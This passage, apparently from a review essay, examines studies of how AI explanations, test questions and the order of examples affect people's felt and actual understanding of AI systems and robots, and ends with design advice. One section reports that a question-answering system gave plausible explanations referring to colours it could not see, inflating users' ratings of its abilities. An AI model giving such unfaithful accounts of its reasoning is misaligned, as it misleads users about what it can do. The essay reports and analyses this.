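| Display | Correct answers (out of 12) | Felt understanding (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|
| List of attributes | 4.6 | 4.70 |
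| Browsing, no chart | 5.2 | 4.98 |
| Browsing, with chart | 6.0 | 5.00 |
| Adjusting, no chart | 6.9 | 5.34 |
| Adjusting, with chart | 7.5 | 5.39 |

Cheng and colleagues conclude that showing the program's workings in a chart improved people's answers but not their sense of understanding, which would be half of the hypothesised pattern. Ratings of understanding hardly changed, but the evidence for better answers is weaker. They report an advantage of about one correct answer for the chart (p < 0.01), but their baseline seems to combine people who browsed without a chart with people who had only the list, since the baseline score is about halfway between those two groups' scores. Between displays that differ only in the chart, the difference is 0.8 answers for browsing and 0.6 for adjusting, which could more easily be due to chance.

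They suggest two explanations, which they did not test. The chart may have shown people how complicated the program was, or the effort of reading it may have made them less confident.

Cheng and colleagues randomly picked the applicants that people browsed, with equal numbers for each verdict, so these were neither hard nor contrastive examples. The adjustable displays are more relevant, because someone who raises one test score and sees the verdict change has made a near miss for herself. People who could do this got more answers right and felt that they understood the program better, though they took about five minutes longer. The benefit may depend on the subject. *Information That Matters* (Schmude, Koesten and colleagues, 2024) reports that Bove and colleagues later found the opposite effect with interactive explanations of car insurance.

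People with a bachelor's degree got about one more answer right than people without one, but didn't rate their understanding higher. Those who knew more about technology did rate their understanding higher, but didn't get more answers right. Two people who give the same rating may therefore differ in how well they understand the system.

### Explanations that change both ratings or neither

Felt and measured understanding can also improve together. In *Why not both?*, Papantonis and Belle (2023) asked 112 people to guess whether someone earned more than $100,000 a year, with help from a model. Adding explanations to the model's prediction and stated confidence significantly improved both kinds of understanding. The examples included both easy and hard cases, and the improvement came from the explanations rather than from choosing harder cases. But Papantonis and Belle also describe a study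 by Wang and Yin in which explanations of single decisions improved measured understanding, while explanations of the model as a whole improved felt understanding.

Waterschoot, Yera Toledo and colleagues (2025), in *With Friends Like These, Who Needs Explanations?*, found no significant effect on either measure. Their 271 participants learned about a program that recommends a restaurant to five friends, one of whom has different tastes from the rest. The program used one of three rules:

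- It chose the restaurant with the highest total rating.
- It chose the restaurant whose lowest rating was highest, so that nobody would hate it.
- It chose the restaurant with the most ratings above 3.

Some people saw an explanation in words, some saw words and a chart, and others saw only the friends' ratings and the program's choices. The friends' disagreements made these examples fairly hard, but they were equally hard for everyone, so the experiment can't show the effect of harder examples.

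The rule mattered more than the explanation. People with the highest-total rule felt they understood the program better than people with the third rule did (p = 0.001). But on the test, people with the second rule were the ones who did significantly better than those with the third (p = 0.024). A designer who wanted the most understandable rule might therefore choose differently depending on whether she looked at felt understanding or test scores.

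### What makes ratings fall

The illusion of explanatory depth suggests that people will rate their own understanding lower once they have to use it. Chromik, Eiband and colleagues looked for this in *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!* (2021), where people learned about a model that predicts whether borrowers will fail to repay a loan. Participants saw a table of 16 loan requests. Red or blue shading on each detail, such as the borrower's number of children, showed how much it had raised or lowered the predicted risk.

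Chromik and colleagues ran the study with 40 people over video calls and with 107 who worked alone online. After each stage, participants rated their understanding on a scale where 4 meant knowing which features mattered more than others and 7 meant knowing exactly how much each value counted.

| Stage just completed | Video call | Alone online |
|---|---|---|
| Looking at predictions without explanations | (skipped) | 4.33 |
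| Exploring the explanations | 4.60 | 4.75 |
| Writing down how the model works | 3.95 | 4.61 |
| Answering eight test questions | 4.10 | 4.63 |
| Seeing their results | 3.73 | 3.64 |

Explanations raised the ratings given by people working alone, but they then got an average of only 2.66 of the eight questions right, compared with 1.86 expected from guessing. People on video calls did little better, averaging 2.85.

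Taking the test did not lower ratings in either group. Most people had just given several wrong answers but apparently couldn't tell, and their ratings fell only when they saw the results. Writing an explanation lowered ratings significantly only on the video calls, where people spent about 11 minutes on it, compared with 7 for those working alone.

This helps to separate effort from discovery. The test took effort and left ratings where they were, while the results required little effort and took a full point off the ratings of people working alone. It looks as if people rated their understanding lower because they had found out that they were wrong. People in the restaurant study by Waterschoot and colleagues also gave lower ratings after their test than before it, however, so a test may sometimes be enough. (The researchers didn't check whether that fall was significant.)

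The lower ratings in the loan study were probably more accurate, but the study had no second test, so nobody knows whether people predicted the model's outputs better after seeing their mistakes. The examples also provide little evidence about hard cases. The model had got half of the 16 loans wrong, but participants were learning how it made predictions, not where it failed. They could compare loans side by side, but the loans usually differed in several ways at once, so they were only loosely contrastive.

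Schmude and colleagues found that ratings fell during conversations. They interviewed 24 people about either a program that predicts job-seekers' chances of finding work or a wristband that detects falls. Each person had half an hour to ask questions before voting on whether to adopt the system. The interviewer answered in words and did not select hard or contrasting examples.

Of the 23 people who rated their understanding before and after, four rated it higher the second time, six rated it lower and 13 gave the same rating. One job-seeker explained, "Because we talked, I realized that I don't understand it." Schmude and colleagues think that learning more can make people aware of how much they still don't know. They cite an earlier experiment by Cheng and colleagues as a case where felt understanding fell as measured understanding rose, but felt understanding in that experiment did not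 rise, rather than falling.

The idea is plausible, but six people against four could easily be chance. Most people had also started with high ratings, so their ratings had more room to fall than to rise. Schmude and colleagues also didn't test anyone, so it is unclear whether the six had learned more than the others.

The interviews show how loosely people use the scale. One retired participant justified a high rating by citing programmes on AI they watched when they couldn't sleep. Schmude and colleagues suggest asking people how much they have learned as well as how much they understand. Someone who has just discovered a gap in her knowledge could then say that she learned a lot but understands less than she thought.

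### Confidence about an agent's goal

Agents in a game are closer to robots. In the Ms. Pac-Man experiment by Towers and colleagues, people used four kinds of explanation to identify the program's goal, two of which were video clips and one-line descriptions.

| Explanation | Correct (guessing gives 25%) | Felt understanding (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Video of the program in a similar situation | 53.0% | 3.56 |
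| Forecast of the rewards it expects | 34.9% | 3.01 |
| One-line description of its next action | 28.7% | 3.50 |
| Picture highlighting what influenced its next action | 22.5% | 3.23 |

The reward forecast comes closest to the full pattern. People felt they understood less from it than from the one-line descriptions, but they identified slightly more goals. It is a poor test of the hypothesis, though, because it was an unfamiliar, technical chart rather than an example of behaviour. Its advantage also came mainly from one goal, which was to lose a life. The forecast for that goal showed negative rewards, which made it easier to identify. People identified it about half the time, compared with about 30% of the time for the other three goals.

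The highlighted pictures misled people in a consistent way. Whatever the program's real goal was, the most common answer was wrong. For example, when the goal was to lose a life, 37 of 100 answers were that the program was trying to eat dots.

People also rated their confidence in each answer. With the videos, higher confidence mostly went with higher accuracy. People were right 38% of the time when they were unconfident or very unconfident, 56% when they were confident and 60% when they were very confident. The videos were chosen because they resembled the scene in question, so they were neither hard nor contrastive.

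Towers and colleagues report that, with the one-line descriptions, accuracy fell as confidence rose. Nearly all of this fall comes from the two ends of the scale, where there were few answers. People were right on 5 of the 9 answers they were very unconfident about and on 10 of the 48 they were very confident about. In the three middle levels, accuracy stayed between 28% and 30%. Guessing would get about 12 of 48 right, so it is safer to conclude that confidence was useless for deciding when to rely on a prediction than that higher confidence meant lower accuracy.

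### Explanations of wrong answers

An explanation can also improve people's opinion of a system that has just failed. Sieker, Junker and colleagues (2024) tested this in *The Illusion of Competence* with systems that answer questions about pictures. Participants always saw the pictures in colour, but for half the questions the system received a greyscale copy. The researchers used only questions that the system answered correctly in colour and wrongly in greyscale, to see whether people would work out that it couldn't see colour.

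Eighty people saw just the answers, and 80 others also saw the system's explanations. In one case the system had to compare the number of large yellow shiny objects with the number of metal ones. Its answer was wrong, and its explanation mentioned a large yellow cylinder, although its copy of the picture had no yellow in it.

| Average rating when the answer was wrong (1 to 5) | Answers only | Answers and explanations |
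|---|---|---|
| Recognises colours | 1.7 | 2.2 |
| Recognises shapes | 2.2 | 2.8 |
| Competent overall | 1.7 | 2.0 |

Explanations raised all of these ratings significantly. The higher rating for shape recognition may have been fair, because shapes are still visible in greyscale, but the system could not recognise colours, so the higher rating for colour recognition was a mistake. People were only partly fooled, since they still gave low ratings to wrong answers, and both groups rated colour recognition below shape recognition.

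Both groups saw the same failures, so the experiment shows the effect of adding explanations to them but not the effect of showing failures alongside successes. It measured what people believed about the system's abilities, but not how well they felt they understood it or how well they could predict its next answer. Still, when designers show people failures, a fluent explanation beside each one may reduce what people learn from it.

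Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, distinguishes explanations that seem understandable, explanations that help people do something, and explanations that reflect how the model reached its answer. The remark about the yellow cylinder is understandable, but it can't accurately describe what the system saw. Someone who relied on explanations like this to predict what a language model will do might feel that she understood it well but predict it badly. Sieker and colleagues used small systems built for the task rather than general chatbots, so the size of the effect may differ with current models.

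### Making people think first

Some designs make people work harder without showing them anything new about the system. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested several designs that make people think before accepting an AI's advice, such as having them make their own decision first. These designs reduced overreliance (following the advice when it is wrong) compared with showing people the advice and an explanation. The designs that reduced overreliance most were also the ones people liked least.

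This resembles the physics classes in which students learned more and enjoyed themselves less. But the experiment measured preference and reliance. Someone can dislike having to decide first and still feel that she understands the system. She can also reject bad advice because she knows the subject, without being able to predict what the system will advise next. The designs also worked by changing what people did, not by showing them examples of failure.

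The Ms. Pac-Man results give only slight support to the idea that thinking longer helps people understand an agent. With the one-line descriptions, people spent longer on the answers they got right than on those they got wrong (p = 0.029), perhaps because they were working out how the action might serve each goal. With the other three explanations, the time spent on right and wrong answers did not differ significantly.

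### What a weak correlation allows

People's ratings of their own understanding are often poor predictors of their test scores. The correlation was almost exactly zero in van der Waa and colleagues' insulin experiment, and Towers and colleagues found no correlation for most of the ratings they collected. This leaves open the hypothesis that a way of presenting a robot could lower felt understanding while raising measured understanding, which would be impossible if the two always rose and fell together.

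It also makes the pattern easy to find by accident. Take any two ways of explaining a system. The chance that people predict better with the one that feels worse is

1/2 − arcsin(r)/π

where r is the correlation between average felt and average measured understanding across ways of explaining it (assuming that both follow bell curves). The chance is 0 if r is 1, 33% if r is 0.5 and 50% if r is 0. The four explanations in the Ms. Pac-Man experiment form six pairs, and in two of them the explanation that felt worse worked better. Cheng and colleagues' five displays form ten pairs, and there it never happened. These are too few explanations to estimate r, but they show that a single pair with the full pattern means little unless there was a reason to expect it.

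Felt and measured understanding can also correlate weakly across people even when their averages rise and fall together across displays. In Cheng and colleagues' experiment, knowledge of technology raised people's ratings and a degree raised their scores, which would weaken the correlation across people. But the displays that produced higher average scores also produced higher average ratings. So even if confident people are often wrong, we can't tell from that how a particular set of examples will affect their confidence.

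To find out whether hard examples cause the pattern, researchers would have to randomly assign people to see either hard or ordinary examples of the same agent, then measure both their felt understanding and their test performance. They should collect the ratings of understanding before anyone sees a test result, because seeing the results was enough to lower the ratings in the loan study.

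## When should hard examples come, and who benefits from them?

Two people who see the same successes and failures of a system in a different order can form different ideas of it. Nourani, Roy and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Anchoring Bias Affects Mental Model Formation and User Reliance*, using a program that searches cooking videos for actions and objects, such as someone peeling an onion. Students used it to check whether kitchen staff followed a list of rules, for example that nobody used pineapple on more than three days a week.

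Four of the rules involved things the program detected reliably, and four involved things it often got wrong. Some students saw the program's strengths first and others saw its weaknesses first, but all of them worked through the same rules and the same 30 videos. About half also saw explanations of the program's answers. The analysis covers 110 people.

| | People who met weaknesses first | Difference in standard deviations |
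|---|---|---|
| Mistakes in checking the rules | Fewer | 0.50 |
| Estimates of how well the program detects its strong items | Further below the truth | 0.49 |
| Confidence in those estimates | Lower | 0.39 |
| Estimates for its weak items | No significant difference | |
| Predictions of its answers | No significant difference | |

*Differences converted from the paper's test statistics. The one for confidence is barely significant.*

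Nourani and colleagues think that people who saw the program's strengths first came to rely on it and accepted its answers even when it was wrong, a tendency researchers call automation bias. People who saw its weaknesses first relied more on their own observations and made fewer mistakes, but they also underrated what the program did well. *Investigating the Importance of First Impressions and Explainable AI* (Nourani, Rahman and colleagues, 2020), an earlier account of the experiment, reports that the program detected each of its strong items with more than 92% accuracy.

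Fewer mistakes about the kitchen don't mean a better understanding of the program. Students correctly predicted whether the program would match a picture to a search about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, and the order in which they saw its strengths and weaknesses made no significant difference. Among students who saw no explanations, seeing the weaknesses first lowered confidence without improving prediction. Lower confidence also went with worse estimates of the program's strengths. Neither result fits the hypothesis.

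### How a first impression filters later examples

For someone who only wants to know how often a robot succeeds, the order of the examples shouldn't matter. The textbook rule adds one to the successes and two to the attempts, then divides the first by the second. Under this rule, a viewer who sees five failures estimates a success rate of 14%, and seeing five successes next raises her estimate to 50%. A viewer who sees the successes first goes from 86% down to the same 50%.

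People can depart from this rule through confirmation bias, which is looking for evidence that fits what they already think. Nourani, Roy and colleagues (2022), in *On the Importance of User Backgrounds and Impressions*, connect this bias with first impressions of AI systems. People can also stop collecting evidence. In the kitchen study, those who saw the program's weaknesses first said they used its explanations less. If someone sees the table-clearing arm drop five glasses and clears the table by hand from then on, she won't see the five successes that should have changed her mind.

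A viewer who sees failures first also has nothing to compare them with. After watching the arm drop five glasses, she can't tell whether it drops only glasses or drops everything. To find out, she has to see it succeed with another object, and by then she may put that success down to luck.

Nourani, King and Ragan (2020), in *The Role of Domain Expertise in User Trust*, found this kind of blanket distrust among people who knew about insects. They showed 111 people 40 pictures of insects and similar creatures, each with a name that supposedly came from an AI system. Of these names, 19 were right and 21 were wrong. Some people saw all the correct names first, and others all the wrong ones. Participants rated their trust after every five pictures.

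Of the 28 experts who saw the correct names first, 21 said their trust started high and then fell, which matched the system's performance. Of the 27 who saw the wrong names first, only eight said their trust rose when the system improved, and 11 said they didn't trust it. One expert noticed that the system had become much more accurate but found its earlier mistakes "too scandalous". Both groups had seen the same pictures, so the difference in their trust came from the order, although low trust is reasonable for a system that is wrong more than half the time. Nobody had to predict which creatures the system would get wrong, so the study can't show whether the distrustful experts had learned where it failed.

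Order effects are not always this strong. *Human Cognitive Biases in Explanation-based Interaction* (Pesenti, Bogani and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments with 713 people in total. Participants saw blurred photographs with a box drawn where a program supposedly saw a face, and they moved the box if it was in the wrong place. In the first experiment, the program was right 60% of the time overall, but halfway through, its accuracy rose from 40% to 80% for some people and fell from 80% to 40% for others. Afterwards the two groups rated it almost identically for accuracy and trustworthiness, at 3.06 and 3.13 out of 7.

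Pesenti and colleagues did find a small effect on behaviour. People who had seen more errors early on agreed with the program slightly less when a photograph was difficult and the box was in the wrong place. In the second experiment, where people believed the program had been updated between two sessions, its accuracy in the first session did not affect how much they agreed with it in the second.

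Two differences between the designs might explain the different results. The insect experts who started with the wrong names saw only mistakes for the first half of the study, while Pesenti and colleagues always mixed in some successes. Their participants also had to judge every photograph, so they couldn't ignore the program, whereas people in the kitchen study could. If these are the reasons, a designer can avoid most of the harm by not opening with a long run of failures.

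None of these studies used a robot. The closest robot evidence comes from Violette and colleagues, whose participants mostly went back to betting on a robot arm after one early failure and two successes. Nourani and colleagues suggest, but did not test, starting with a system's strengths, showing occasional errors, and explaining why each error happens.

### Teaching in a loop

A fixed sequence can also fail because people learn at different speeds. In Lee and colleagues' 2022 study, surprising demonstrations made people less accurate on easy tests, perhaps because the lessons moved on too quickly. They designed their 2024 method to detect when this happens. After a short lesson from a simulated robot, the learner predicts the robot's path in a new setting. If she gets it wrong, she sees the right answer and another demonstration aimed at her mistake, then takes another test.

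The method needs an estimate of what the learner currently believes. The 2022 model permanently removed any belief that a demonstration had ruled out, so it couldn't cope with a learner who had watched the demonstration and missed the point. The 2024 version uses a particle filter, which keeps many guesses about her beliefs and adjusts how likely each one is:

1. Start with a large set of guesses, called particles. Each is a set of reward weights that the learner might believe in.
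2. After a demonstration, make the guesses that conflict with it less likely. The worse the conflict, the bigger the cut.
3. After a test, make the guesses that conflict with her answer less likely.
4. Rescale the probabilities so that they add up to 100%. If a few guesses now hold most of the probability, draw a new set concentrated around them.
5. Take a varied sample of the guesses, work out which path each would lead her to expect, and use this to choose the next demonstration or test.

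In symbols, the update for each guess is

new probability = old probability × fit with the latest evidence / total

where the total is the sum of the top line over all the guesses.

The next demonstration should be neither too easy nor too hard. Lee and colleagues take this idea from the psychologist Lev Vygotsky, who called the range between the two the zone of proximal development. Each demonstration adds one new limit on the weights. For example, one demonstration might show the lower limit on the penalty for mud, and the next might show the upper limit.

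### One learner, two rounds

Suppose the program has only three guesses about the learner's belief, which are that the penalty for mud is 1, 3 or 6 points. The true penalty is 3, and each step has a penalty of 1. To keep the sums simple, the program cuts any guess that conflicts with the latest evidence to a fifth of its weight, then rescales the weights.

| What happens | Thinks mud costs 1 | Thinks it costs 3 | Thinks it costs 6 |
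|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| The robot takes two extra steps to avoid mud | 9% | 45% | 45% |
| It goes through mud to save four steps | 14% | 71% | 14% |
| **Test:** she predicts that it will take four extra steps | 9% | 45% | 45% |
| The robot goes through mud again, in a simpler setting | 14% | 71% | 14% |
| **Test:** she predicts that it will go through the mud | 16% | 81% | 3% |

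In the first round, she watches two demonstrations, and the program calculates that she has probably understood both. The test shows the same choice in a more cluttered setting, so she can't answer by recognising the picture. Her wrong answer cancels the second demonstration's effect on the program's estimate, which is again that she may well overestimate the penalty for mud.

The second round deals with that mistake. She sees the right answer and then a new demonstration with little else to distract her. Repeating the two-step detour would be too easy now, because all the likely guesses already predict it, and adding the battery charger would probably be too hard. She passes the next test, so the robot moves on to a lesson about recharging. If she had failed again, it would have kept giving her tests and feedback, without further demonstrations, until she got one right.

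### Did the loop help?

Lee and colleagues compared three versions in the delivery game and the harder skateboard game. After excluding two of the 206 participants, they had 68 people in each group. One group only watched demonstrations, another also took tests and saw the correct answers, and the third got the full loop, with extra demonstrations and repeated tests. In every group, the median number of demonstrations and tests was 11 for the delivery game and 22 for the skateboard game.

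Average regret was 0.42 with demonstrations only, 0.29 with tests and feedback alone, and 0.24 with the full loop. Only the full loop was significantly better than demonstrations only (p = 0.027). Most of its improvement came from the skateboard game, where it cut regret from 0.62 to 0.33. The averages imply a much smaller drop in the delivery game, from about 0.22 to 0.15.

The groups' ratings did not differ significantly for how well people felt they understood the robot (p = 0.41), how much they thought each demonstration or test had helped (p = 0.22) or how focused they felt (p = 0.21). The exception was usability in the skateboard game, which people rated 2.64 out of 5 if they got tests without extra demonstrations and 3.21 if they only watched. Several people in the lower-rating group said they wanted more demonstrations to clear up their confusion. Lee and colleagues suspect that people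 find it frustrating to discover a gap in their understanding and get no help with it.

The experiment is good evidence that the whole package works, but it doesn't show which part was responsible. Tests and feedback alone produced about 70% of the reduction in regret, though their effect was not significant. No group got extra demonstrations chosen at random, so we also can't tell how much the particle filter added. A simpler program that repeated whatever the learner had missed might have done as well.

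### Who can make use of a difficulty?

The insect study also included people who knew little about insects. They trusted the system whether its correct or incorrect names came first, and they overestimated its accuracy. Nourani and colleagues think these novices couldn't recognise the errors. If so, seeing an error early would make no difference to them. Someone watching a robot in a chemical plant may have the same problem, because dangerous and routine actions can look alike to her.

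Even a difficulty that a learner notices can be too much for her. Chen, Castro-Alonso and colleagues explain this by the limits of working memory, which holds what a person is thinking about at one time, in *Undesirable Difficulty Effects in the Learning of High-Element Interactivity Materials* (2018). To solve 2x + 5 = 3, a beginner has to keep track of more than a dozen connected pieces, including the symbols and how they relate. An expert recognises the whole equation as one familiar thing, which leaves working memory free for an added difficulty.

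Testing is one of the difficulties best supported by evidence. Chen and colleagues cite two reviews that found average benefits of 0.50 and 0.56 standard deviations. But they also describe two experiments in which primary school children learning to read a bus timetable did better when they studied a second worked example than when they had to solve a problem themselves. In a third experiment, the children were tested a week later, and practising on problems still gave no advantage.

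Teaching methods that help beginners can hold back people who know more, which psychologists call the expertise reversal effect. Tetzlaff and colleagues combined 60 studies with almost 6,000 participants. According to Learning and the Brain's *One Size Doesn’t Fit All*, they found that learners with little prior knowledge did 0.505 standard deviations better with more support, while those who knew a lot did better with less. If scores follow a bell curve, a typical beginner with more support would do better than about 69% of beginners with less.

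Moving someone from one group to the other may not take years of study. *The expertise reversal effect concerning instructional explanations* (2012) describes an experiment in which 93 students learned about statistics. The researchers made some of them "experts" by giving them a clearer introduction with added examples and illustrations. This produced the reversal on questions that required students to apply what they had learned, but not on questions that only tested memory. A good introduction to a robot might likewise prepare people for harder examples.

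But general familiarity with a subject may not be enough. Hendrick discusses a 2024 study by Buchin and Mulligan in which students trained in a subject learned a new topic in it no better than a topic from an unfamiliar subject. They didn't do better at recall practice either, although the familiar subject felt easier. Knowing the specific things the next lesson builds on may help more. In a lesson about a robot, these would include its task, the actions it can take and what counts as a mistake.

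Everyone in Lee and colleagues' 2024 study started as a novice, because coloured shapes represented the mud and other objects. The full loop helped most in the skateboard game, although Chen and colleagues' account implies that testing should help novices least in a complicated task like that one. The extra demonstrations may explain this, because they gave people who failed a test more to study. People found the tests hard to use when they came without that support.

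It therefore seems sensible to give novices a few ordinary examples first, tell them clearly when the robot has made a mistake, and add hard cases one at a time. People who already know the task could probably start with the hard cases. This is an inference from classrooms, since Lee and colleagues didn't compare novices with experts.

### What a designer can do

For the arm that clears tables, a designer might first show the viewer the arm safely moving a mug and a plate, and tell her that it succeeds with 90 objects in 100. The viewer then predicts what will happen to an opaque glass, and watches the arm hold it. She makes another prediction for a transparent glass of the same shape and weight, and watches the arm drop it. Nobody has tested this exact sequence, and the evidence for its parts varies.

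**Demonstrations should mix hard and ordinary cases.** In Sequeira and Gervasio's study of game-playing agents, an equal mix avoided the worst misjudgements, though it wasn't always the best choice. The advice to begin with successes comes from the studies of kitchens and insects.

Clips should come with a statement of how often each kind of case occurs, because viewers can't work this out from a selection. Stating the success rate improved people's predictions in Sheidlower and colleagues' study with real robot results. But that study described failures in words, so it doesn't show how well a stated rate corrects the impression left by vivid clips.

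**Designers should ask people for a prediction before revealing the outcome.** Lee and colleagues tested this with simulated robots as part of the full loop. The evidence for prediction on its own comes mostly from classroom research, where the benefit of testing depends on the material and on what learners already know. Designers should have another demonstration ready for people who predict incorrectly.

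**Users' ratings alone aren't enough for choosing examples.** Ratings can mislead in classrooms, and Lee's thesis showed that they can also mislead with simulated robots, by comparing a list of reward weights with demonstrations combined with tests. Designers can better judge which examples work by testing people's predictions on new cases, including ordinary ones. Ratings can still help designers find where people are stuck, as the complaints about tests without extra demonstrations show.
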